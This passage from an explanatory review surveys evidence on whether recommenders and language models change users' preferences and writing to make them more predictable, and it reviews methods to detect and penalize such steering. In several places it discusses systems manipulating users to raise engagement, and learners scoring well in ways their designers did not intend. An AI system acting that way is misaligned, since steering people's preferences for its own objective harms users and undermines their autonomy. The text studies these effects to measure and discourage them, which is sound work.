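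Researchers have tried to separate what YouTube offers from what people choose. Ribeiro and colleagues traced paths through recommended channels toward radical content. This kind of audit shows where recommendations can lead, but not how many people go there. Other studies that Gauthier and colleagues cite found little evidence of filter bubbles. Researchers can help separate the two influences by giving an automated account a real person's viewing history and having it follow only recommendations. Any difference between what the account watches and what the person watched next reflects the person's own choices. But an automated account has no preferences to change, so researchers can't use it to test whether recommendations change people.

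Platforms may also add variety because it is good for business. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, broadening their listening would help a recommender maximize long-term subscriptions. It might not help one that maximizes immediate clicks, so the same company could widen or narrow its users' listening depending on which goal it sets for the recommender.

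### The search for direct evidence

zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence of Russell's claim in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The post accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could change people to make them more predictable, but doubted that this was already happening. Changing people this way seems hard, so any benefit to the algorithm might be lost in noise, or be tiny compared with the benefit of showing people things they already want to click on.

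The replies contained arguments and anecdotes, but no measurements of predictability. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to manage its notifications. Such a system can take later results into account, so it could in theory have an incentive to change users' preferences. The commenter said it was unclear whether a myopic system would have worked just as well. Another commenter argued that news organizations already change people's politics, so an algorithm that directs people to them will also change people's politics.

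A third commenter, reallyeli, preferred the simpler explanation that extreme political content gets clicks anyway, so any change in users would be a by-product. A similar online inquiry in 2022 found papers on how recommenders could change users and one practitioner's report that customers adapt to recommenders, but no data on whether users become more predictable.

zdgroff also proposed an experiment. Researchers would give one group of people a recommender and another group none, then put both groups in the same environment and see whether the first had become more predictable. Because everyone would then have the same options, a remaining difference would be evidence of a lasting change in the people who had used the recommender. As zdgroff noted, though, the experiment would not separate changes in preferences from changes in what people know.

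It also would not show why the algorithm had this effect, as reallyeli objected. To find out, reallyeli suggested letting an algorithm choose between content that people are very likely to click on and content they are less likely to click on but that makes those who do click more polarized. An algorithm that chose the second would give up immediate clicks, which would be hard to explain unless it benefited from the change in its users.

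Experiments clearly show that recommenders change what people choose. Experiments on feeds found an effect on political attitudes on X but detected none on Facebook or Instagram. The closest evidence on whether recommendations make people more predictable is the fall in entropy on Spotify, which faded after the experiment. None of these experiments tested whether people click more because they have become more predictable, or whether training a recommender to get clicks leads it to make people more predictable.

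## Language models and the narrowing of human writing and opinion

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and its training loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, on average. People then use the model to draft essays, emails and stories, and developers collect some of that text to train later models. Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California, in an article from USC Dornsife, describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle. If writing becomes more uniform as a result, it should be easier for the next model to predict.

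The loop could narrow writing as a by-product, as with many recommenders, without any incentive to make people alike. When a model is trained to predict a fixed collection of text, its outputs can't change that collection, so the training doesn't favor models that would simplify future writing. Training on user feedback can reward a model for influencing people, but the narrowing could happen without that reward.

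Suppose 30% of people choose a river when they think of their own metaphor for time, and half of all writers take a model's suggestion instead. If the model always suggests the most common metaphor, like the app that always suggested a reader's favorite topic, the share rises to 65%. Retraining the model on this text doesn't raise the share further, because the model already suggests a river every time. If everyone stopped using the model, the share would return to 30%. But if people picked up the habit and half of them came to choose a river even on their own, the share would rise to 75%, and it would fall only to 50% if everyone stopped using the model.

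Researchers have looked for uniformity in models' answers, in text that people write with a model's help, and in what people produce after the help ends. Only uniformity in the third would be a lasting change in the environment.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

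Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. These 617 answers were only as varied as 1.86 equally common metaphors would be, an entropy of about 0.9 bits. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it an unusually favorable example for the claim that models answer alike.

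*Artificial Hivemind* also counts pairs of answers whose similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, and compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same prompt share a subject and format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format leave some of the similarity unexplained.

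According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared chatbots with people, which the original study didn't do. They gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. Individually, the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the similarity.

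Wenger and Kenett tried to increase variety by making the chatbots' word choices more random, but this produced nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied answers by changing the prompt. So how uniform a model's answers are depends partly on how people use it.

### Text written with a model's help

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

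Stories written with access to one GPT-4 idea were rated 5.4% more novel than stories people wrote alone, and those written with access to five were rated 8.1% more novel. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the stories became more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These changes are small on the full scale, but the scores of unassisted stories covered a range of only 8.1 points. The assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to them.

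Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the tool while readers get a narrower range of stories. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) similarly argues that incentives can spread homogenization even when people know the collective harm it does. These incentives belong to the writers and would have the same effect even if the model's only objective were to predict text.

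AI suggestions can also make one group of people write more like another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which the suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than Indians. If a model has learned mostly from Western text, it would presumably predict Western-style writing better. This resembles the Tetris agent that arranged its pieces to match a pattern its model already predicted, except that nobody rewarded the writing assistant for the match.

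Models can make the style of writing more uniform while leaving its content mostly unchanged. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. When models polished or rewrote texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, but the core content remained. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes the part of the study that tracked Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and other writing over time. Variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was associated with further declines. The decline doesn't show that people write more uniformly on their own, since these collections can include text that models wrote or edited. It also doesn't directly measure how well a model could predict the texts, since texts of similar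 complexity can say completely different things.

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect, which was strongest when people generated ideas for a specific problem. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average homogeneity score with AI would be higher than about 63% of scores without it.

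Giving different people different help may reduce the narrowing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may lead many writers to similar ideas, while several specialized ones could expose them to more possibilities. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a benefit from assistants with varied personas.

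Image generators provide another contrary result. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that, after the release of the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, creators who used AI contributed novel ideas faster than those who didn't. Midjourney, an earlier generator, at first led a small group to contribute most of the new ideas, but the contributors later became more diverse. These findings and those of the writing studies could both be true. If 90 artists start to paint the same scene and 10 invent new ones, the typical pair of paintings becomes more alike even as the number of distinct ideas grows.

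### What remains after people stop using a model

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for a month. Each day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and worked on a product design problem. Thirty-one of them could use ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge. The table shows how similar each group's ideas were in the everyday-object task.

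| Day | Group that never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6 (one group uses ChatGPT) | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| 7 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity disappeared once they lost access, but on day 30 their ideas were still more alike than the other group's. The gap of 0.06 is statistically significant, but it comes from one object and about 30 people per group. Scores also vary a lot between objects, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 even among students who never used ChatGPT. A second measure, the area each group's ideas covered on a two-dimensional map, was the same for both groups on day 7 but smaller for the ChatGPT group on day 30. The effect may have grown during three weeks without the tool, but a chance difference on the last task could produce the same pattern.

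A larger experiment found that the type of help matters. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), 460 people thought of new uses for three objects. Some got ideas from GPT-4o, some got strategies for finding ideas, and the rest got no help. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone worked alone on a fourth object. The three groups' ideas were about equally varied while help was available, but in the solo round, the people who had seen strategies came up with more similar ideas as a group.

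The paper reports no such lasting effect from the ready-made ideas. People may forget a list of uses for a shoe but apply a strategy to the next object, which would make strategies more likely to have a lasting effect. But the solo round came within minutes, so the experiment can't show how long that effect lasts.

Researchers can look for lasting changes in a much larger population by studying speech. People can paste a model's words into an essay without learning them, but not into a spontaneous conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both machine learning abstracts and conference talks. But speakers often prepare their talks, and may use a model to do it.

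Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. They compared each word that ChatGPT favors with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favored most, 28 became more common.

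Use of "delve" later declined, and by the end of the data in April 2026 it was 15% below its expected level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained above theirs. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer OpenAI models also favor it much less. Both changes work against the feedback loop between models and speakers.

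Speech doesn't necessarily become more predictable when people use a model's characteristic words more often, either. As with low click rates, entropy rises when a rare option becomes more common, so the next word can become harder to guess even as speakers adopt the model's vocabulary. Entropy would fall only if "delve" became common enough to displace the alternatives.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people each played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. This is strong evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words, though it covers only one session. Yakura and colleagues say the effect is about as large in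 conversations between humans, but a chatbot can have the same influence on millions of people at once.

The case for a lasting change thus rests on a few experiments, the longest lasting a month, and on shifts in spoken vocabulary that partly reversed. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that homogenization persists, but told Dolan that this evidence was preliminary.

Persistence matters for retraining because of model collapse, which *The convergence paradox* describes as the narrowing of a model's outputs when it learns from earlier models' text. Fresh human writing could restore variety, but Yakura and colleagues argue that it can no longer serve as an independent source, since even unassisted speech now carries some of the models' habits. Word frequencies can't measure how much variety human writing has lost.

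### The lock-in hypothesis

Opinions could circulate the same way words do. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to hold false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly makes noisy observations of it that are correct on average. A language model combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. Each user then combines the report with their own evidence, unaware that the report already includes their earlier beliefs. As a result, they count the same evidence twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the language model.

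Here *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight users give to the model's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this product is at most 1, and no one's does otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.12. The product is 1.44, so after ten trips the group's earliest evidence carries about 38 times its original weight. New observations keep arriving, but they can't outweigh evidence whose weight grows exponentially, so the group becomes more and more certain of an estimate that includes the errors in its first few observations. With weights of 0.08, the product is 0.64, so recycled evidence fades with each trip and new observations gradually correct the early errors.

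Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak because, with 100 users, both weights only need to exceed 0.1. But this depends on the language model adding up its users' confidence. If the model instead gave all 100 users together the weight of one person, the weight it gives each user (λ₁) would be 0.01, and lock-in would require users to trust the model more than themselves. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also say that fact-checking and abilities that models gain independently of humans could counteract lock-in.

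Double counting may also be avoidable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to discount reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop with three rounds of recycled reports, the training reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average.

The mathematical model also shows why agreement alone isn't evidence of lock-in. People converge on the truth below the threshold and on an error above it, and in both cases their opinions become more alike and easier to predict.

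Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with language models. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with different opinions on a topic and an authority that summarized their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court, for example, the group was split into two camps at first but had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The researchers instructed the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The convergence may therefore reflect how this model responds to such instructions more than how people change their minds.

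Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and sorted them into a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, a collection scores 0.5 if that branch has 1,000 concepts for every pair, and close to 1 if it is the whole tree for every pair. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

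Over the year, diversity on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger result comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users should change gradually, so Qiu and colleagues looked for sudden bends in the trend at those dates. They found downward bends at all three switches they could test, although other measures of diversity did not always show the same change. At one switch, topic entropy bent upward, though not significantly.

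They also followed the most active 1% of users, which helps rule out the possibility that diversity fell only because different people were using the site. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the associations were statistically significant.

Even a real drop at each update would not establish the loop. A new version may differ from the old one in its abilities, its style and the requests it refuses, any of which could change what people ask. The drop would support the hypothesis only if it occurred because the new version had learned from people influenced by earlier versions, and the study didn't test this. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. If someone starts using it mainly for homework on one political topic, their messages will look less diverse even though their opinions haven't changed.

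Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They propose randomized experiments to test whether chatbot replies cause the narrowing, for example by using a browser extension to alter the replies for some users.

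## Telling a changed environment from a better model

A recommender's error rate can fall because its model has improved or because its users have become easier to predict. To tell which has happened, a test has to vary the model and the users one at a time.

### Frozen models and holdout groups

A frozen model is one that its developers have stopped training, so if it makes fewer errors on one set of data than on another, the reason must lie in the data. To find out what would have happened without the system, operators keep it away from a randomly chosen set of people, called a holdout group.

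Suppose a platform has kept last year's model, along with some of last year's data that it didn't use to train either that model or the current one. It also chose a holdout group a year ago. It now measures four error rates.

| Model | Data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Last year's | 40% |
| New | Last year's | 34% |
| New | This year's, from the holdout group | 31% |
| New | This year's, from current users | 25% |

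The error has fallen by 15 points, from 40% to 25%. On last year's data, the new model's error is 6 points lower than the old model's, so learning accounts for 6 points. The new model's error is another 9 points lower on current users than on last year's data, and learning can't explain this because the model is the same. On the holdout group, which went through the same year without the recommender, the new model's error is 3 points lower than on last year's data. Outside changes, such as an election that everyone reads about, therefore account for 3 of the 9 points, and steering accounts for the other 6.

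These shares depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose the old model errs on 35% of current users' data. If we start from that figure, the changed data accounts for 5 points and the better model for 10, instead of 9 and 6. The 4-point difference appears only when the new model and the changed data are combined, perhaps because users have picked up habits that only the new model recognizes. The order in the table matches the formula Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use to separate learning from steering.

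The groups also need to be large. With 1,000 independent predictions in each, chance alone could shift the 6-point gap by about 4 points in either direction, compared with a little over 1 point with 10,000.

### What can spoil the comparison

If current users send links to friends in the holdout group, the recommender affects that group indirectly. Suppose the holdout group's error would have been 33% without these links. Outside changes would then account for only 1 point and steering for 8, so the test would have understated steering. Holding out whole towns or circles of friends would reduce this problem. A holdout group unaffected by language models may not exist, because words the models use unusually often have already spread into unscripted speech.

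If hard-to-predict users leave, the test can appear to show steering even if no individual has changed. Suppose the model mispredicts 25% of the choices made by four fifths of users and 55% of those made by the rest, for an average of 31%, as in the holdout group. If all the hard-to-predict users quit, the average falls to 25%, which accounts for the whole 6-point gap. To check, the platform can compare the people who stayed with people in the holdout group who had similar records a year ago. It could also pay some of those who left to keep taking part in the study.

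A model trained on current users may also do badly on the holdout group because its training data includes nobody like them. Suppose the recommender has moved its users from politics to sport, but both groups are equally regular in their habits. A new model trained on the sports fans would still make more errors on the holdout group. The platform can check for this by training another model on the same amount of data from the holdout group. If that model gets 28% of the group's choices wrong, only 3 points of the 6-point gap reflect a difference in how predictable the groups are. The same mismatch can make the model's improvement look smaller than it is, because a model trained on this year's habits may fit last year's data poorly.

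During the test, current users and the holdout group should choose from the same options, as in the experiment that zdgroff proposed. Otherwise, a short recommendation list could make current users look more predictable. What the holdout group sees for the rest of the year also matters, because a list of popular products, like the one Wayfair used for comparison, can change what people buy too.

### Working from ordinary records

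Researchers can sometimes detect a system's influence from its ordinary records, without a holdout group. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses the system's own prediction as an extra input for predicting the outcome. If the outcome still depends on the prediction after the method accounts for everything the system knew about the person, the prediction probably influenced the outcome.

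Telling a changed environment from a better model requires records of the predictions, and it can fail even with perfect records. Suppose a video has a quality score *x*, the platform always predicts that people will watch it for 2*x* minutes, and they watch for 3*x* minutes. People may be responding only to quality. Or quality may account for *x* minutes, and the prominence the platform gives the video based on its prediction may account for the other 2*x*. Both explanations fit every video perfectly, because the platform always makes the same prediction for videos of the same quality.

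Adding small random amounts to the predictions lets a platform tell the two explanations apart. Raising one prediction by a minute leaves watch time unchanged if the model has only become more accurate, but adds a minute if the predictions change how long people watch. Predictions with only a few possible values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", can also work, because people just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but get different predictions. A platform whose predictions vary smoothly and contain no randomness may be unable to measure its own influence, however much data it has.

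### Limits on anyone's accuracy

Another approach is to estimate people's predictability without using the platform's model. Xu and colleagues use entropy to calculate an upper limit on prediction accuracy. This limit depends on people's behavior, so a better model can't raise it.

The formula based on Fano's inequality starts from the maximum entropy possible when the best guess is right with a given probability. Entropy is highest when all the other options are equally likely, so the formula assumes that they are. This maximum falls as the best guess becomes more reliable, so a person's behavior can be predicted no more accurately than the level at which the maximum equals their entropy. Because the maximum is a concave function of accuracy, the limit also holds for average accuracy over many different histories.

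This limit may be unreachable. Suppose a reader picks four topics 60%, 30%, 5% and 5% of the time, regardless of earlier picks. The entropy is 1.40 bits and the formula gives a limit of 69%, but no forecaster can be right more than 60% of the time. The limit is too high because the formula treats the three less popular topics as equally likely.

The assumed number of options makes a bigger difference. If an analyst counts all 1,000 topics in the app instead of the four the reader ever picks, the same entropy gives a limit of 91%. Xu and colleagues warn that this is a serious problem for recommendation data. Records of people's movements typically involve hundreds of possible places, but a recommender may have hundreds of millions of items. If a platform adds items a user ignores, the user's entropy stays the same while the estimated limit rises, which could look like drift.

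The older method often gave accuracy limits above 50% even for highly random behavior. One proposed remedy is to lengthen the recommendation list until accuracy stops improving much, and to use that length as the number of options. Another is to keep the relative probabilities of the top few items, instead of treating every item except the first as equally likely. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also criticizes such accuracy limits because they are sensitive to the number of options and distorted when predictability is low.

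Entropy is hard to estimate from short histories. A common method, based on Lempel–Ziv data compression, measures repetition. For each position in a history of *n* picks, it finds the length of the shortest run of picks starting there that has not appeared earlier. If every run from that position has appeared before, it uses the number of remaining picks plus one. The entropy estimate is log₂ *n* divided by the average of these lengths.

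A reader who picks politics every time has an entropy of zero, but this method estimates it at 0.95 bits after 10 picks, 0.26 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. The reader seems to become more predictable without changing. A platform that estimated entropy from its users' growing histories could therefore find drift where there was none.

*Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (2017) reports that the Lempel–Ziv method is biased for short sequences. The alternatives it examines need less data, but researchers must specify in advance how many earlier choices affect the next one. According to *Entropic measures of individual mobility patterns* (2013), Lempel–Ziv estimates also get worse as the number of distinct places grows. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) concludes that real records of people's movements are too short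 for the method to converge to the right value. Comparing current users with a holdout group over histories of equal length should remove much of this bias, though not all if the groups behave very differently.

Small choices in the calculation can also change the estimate. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) tests estimates on artificial sequences with known predictability and covers the error from mixing logarithm bases. If a program calculates entropy with natural logarithms but the predictability limit with base 2, a fair coin will appear up to 81% predictable. The choice of categories also affects the result. Xu and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which the estimated predictability of people's movements rose from about 90% to 93% when the researchers divided the map into larger areas.

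Even when the limit really does rise, the rise alone doesn't show what caused it. Xu and colleagues also describe a study of mobile phone records from about 1.9 million people in Haiti before and after the 2010 earthquake. People's estimated predictability was about 80% after the earthquake, slightly higher than before. Without a holdout group, an analyst could easily attribute such a rise to whatever learning system people were using.

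### How far a platform can move its users

Performative power measures how much a platform could change what its users do, whether or not it does so. In the definition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present, *z*(*u*) is the data that user *u* produces now and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is the data the same user would produce if the platform took action *f*, such as changing its ranking algorithm. Performative power is then

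*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f*, of the average over users of E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*ᶠ(*u*)]

Performative power, *P*, matters here because it limits what a platform can gain by steering. Under certain conditions, the performative risk of the model that best fits current data is above the lowest achievable level by at most a constant times *P*. If *P* is zero, the platform can improve only by learning. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalizing predictions increases a firm's power. Competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces their performative power to zero.

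Researchers can't try every possible action, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on performative power. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such effects for online search. Their example was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring Google's shopping service in search results.

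In one study, a browser extension rearranged search pages before users saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide ads and shopping boxes. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024, and analyzed 45,625 of them. They left out each person's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed how people behaved.

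On Google, the first result normally got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and to 16% when it moved down two. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, ads and boxes together reduced the first result's clicks by 44% compared with pages without them. When the result was also moved down one place, the reduction was 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply these results to a hypothetical rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those visitors click through when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results page removes about 53% of those top-two clicks, Google can redirect roughly 30% of the site's traffic.

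Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, its data would therefore support whichever of these orders it used. Relevance also affected clicks, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. The results for Bing come from only about 600 searches. For detecting drift, though, the main limitation is the assumption that a rearranged page doesn't affect what people do in later searches. That is reasonable for measuring immediate clicks, but it excludes the kind of lasting change that would count as drift. Power over clicks also doesn't necessarily make people more predictable, since a platform could use it to spread clicks more evenly, which would make them harder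 to predict.

### Which changes are legitimate

Even if a perfect test shows that a system lowered its error by changing people, the system may still be doing something good. Before a lesson, pupils give many different answers to 7 × 8, and afterwards nearly all of them answer 56. A program that predicts their answers becomes more accurate because the teacher has changed the pupils. A collision alarm also changes how drivers behave, and so does a feed that makes people angry because angry people click reliably. Error rates and entropy can't distinguish the feed from the lesson or the alarm. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

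The simplest criterion is whether a change serves the designer's purpose. Schools want pupils to learn, and alarm makers want drivers to brake. Krueger and colleagues use a similar criterion in their unit tests, where a learner fails if it scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. The criterion is easy to apply if designers state their purpose in advance.

But the designer's purpose may itself be the problem. A company that sets out to make its app addictive passes this test. Franklin and colleagues point out that commercial recommenders serve the platform's interests. They also discuss "sludge", techniques that discourage people from doing what is good for them or encourage self-defeating behavior, often by making something needlessly slow or complicated. A subscription that is hard to cancel may work as its designer intended. Harmless accidents can also fail the test, as when a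 music app's users come to love jazz although nobody planned it.

Ashton and Franklin would ask the users instead. They argue that a recommender has to account for meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them would welcome a recommender gradually giving them the taste, while someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't might not welcome a recommender deepening that enjoyment.

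People also care about how their preferences change. A person may want to become more interested in politics by reading, but not because an app exploited their loneliness. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users before showing something likely to change them, much as film ratings do. It could also show users its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it. But Ashton and Franklin don't think openness is enough, because people can be manipulated even when they know how it works.

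The most serious objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences. A feed that made people angry might also lead them to see anger as a mark of integrity, and they would then endorse the change if asked afterwards. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but people often can't judge a change until they have gone through it. A child who hates piano practice may be glad of it at 30. Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

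Philosophers and economists often appeal to what people would want if they had full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions already favor one kind of preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, not when they reflect calmly. They also argue that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, someone who loves pop but mildly wishes they liked opera shouldn't get a feed full of opera.

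The remaining criterion compares how users changed with how they would have changed without the system. It doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are good, and a holdout group can supply the comparison. However, choosing the baseline requires judgment. People without the system might use a rival app, watch television or talk to their neighbors, and each would change them differently. Carroll and colleagues penalize recommenders for unnatural changes, and define natural changes as those that would follow from random recommendations. Almost nobody lives in an environment of random recommendations, and Ashton and Franklin consider the definition inadequate.

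The main objection to judging a recommender by how far it moves people from a baseline is that people welcome some of the changes it causes. By that measure, a good teacher is as suspect as a manipulative feed, because pupils would not have learned the same things alone. A feed that hardened the views of people who would have become extreme anyway would look harmless. A holdout group also shows only how people change on average, so it can't show what would have happened to a particular user.

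The baseline is therefore better for finding changes than for judging whether they are acceptable, and users' own views are a better guide to that. But users may endorse a change because the system taught them to. To avoid this problem, researchers could describe the change to a holdout group, which the system has not influenced, at least directly, and ask whether they would want the same to happen to them. This would work well for a feed that makes people angrier, which outsiders can easily imagine, but less well for a taste in music they have never heard.

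## Penalties and training designs that discourage steering

Designers can discourage a system from steering people by penalizing it for changing them, or by training it so that it gains nothing from doing so. But a poorly chosen penalty can reward interference, and people can change even when the system has no incentive to change them.

### Penalizing departures from "safe" preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting before deployment how a recommender would change users' preferences. The method uses a platform's logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose. The logs don't contain preferences, so a neural network estimates them from each user's history. A formula called a choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training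 adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit those in the logs.

The network can then simulate users. A new recommender proposes a list, and the program draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds the list and the choice to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change. Related networks infer a user's initial preferences and estimate how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender.

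Carroll and colleagues pick a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalize departures from them, without trying to define harmful changes. In one safe shift, preferences stay as they were at the start, and in another, they develop as they would with a recommender that shows items at random.

Write *r*(*u*) for the engagement that a chosen item would get from someone with preferences *u*. Let *u*ₜ be the user's actual preferences at step *t*, *u*₀ the initial ones, and *v*ₜ the ones a random recommender would have produced. The distance from a safe shift is the engagement lost when the safe preferences, instead of the actual ones, judge the same choices:

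*D*(safe) = Σ E[*r*(*u*ₜ) − *r*(safeₜ)]

The penalized objective is total engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances:

Σ E[*r*(*u*ₜ)] − *w*₁*D*(*u*₀) − *w*₂*D*(*v*)

Both distances contain *r*(*u*ₜ). If *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to less than 1, collecting terms and dividing by 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂ gives an equivalent objective:

Σ E[*r*(*u*ₜ) + *w*₁′*r*(*u*₀) + *w*₂′*r*(*v*ₜ)]

Carroll and colleagues set both new weights to 1, equivalent to original weights of one third. The recommender therefore has to find items that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed.

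### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two. Users start with preferences near 130° and gradually adopt ones they expect the content around them to satisfy.

The simulated users also choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80°, and much less randomly near 270°. Users who choose less randomly pick more items that match their preferences, so they engage more. The incentive that Russell describes is therefore built into the simulation. The simulation can show whether training exploits that incentive, but not whether real platforms have it.

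With a random feed, preferences drifted toward 80°. Suppose a recommender instead moves a user from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item there. The item scores 1 on the user's current preferences, −0.77 on their initial ones and −0.98 on preferences at 80°, for a total of −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and picked an item there, the total would have been 2.64.

The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users for myopic training and for long-horizon training, which also counts later results.

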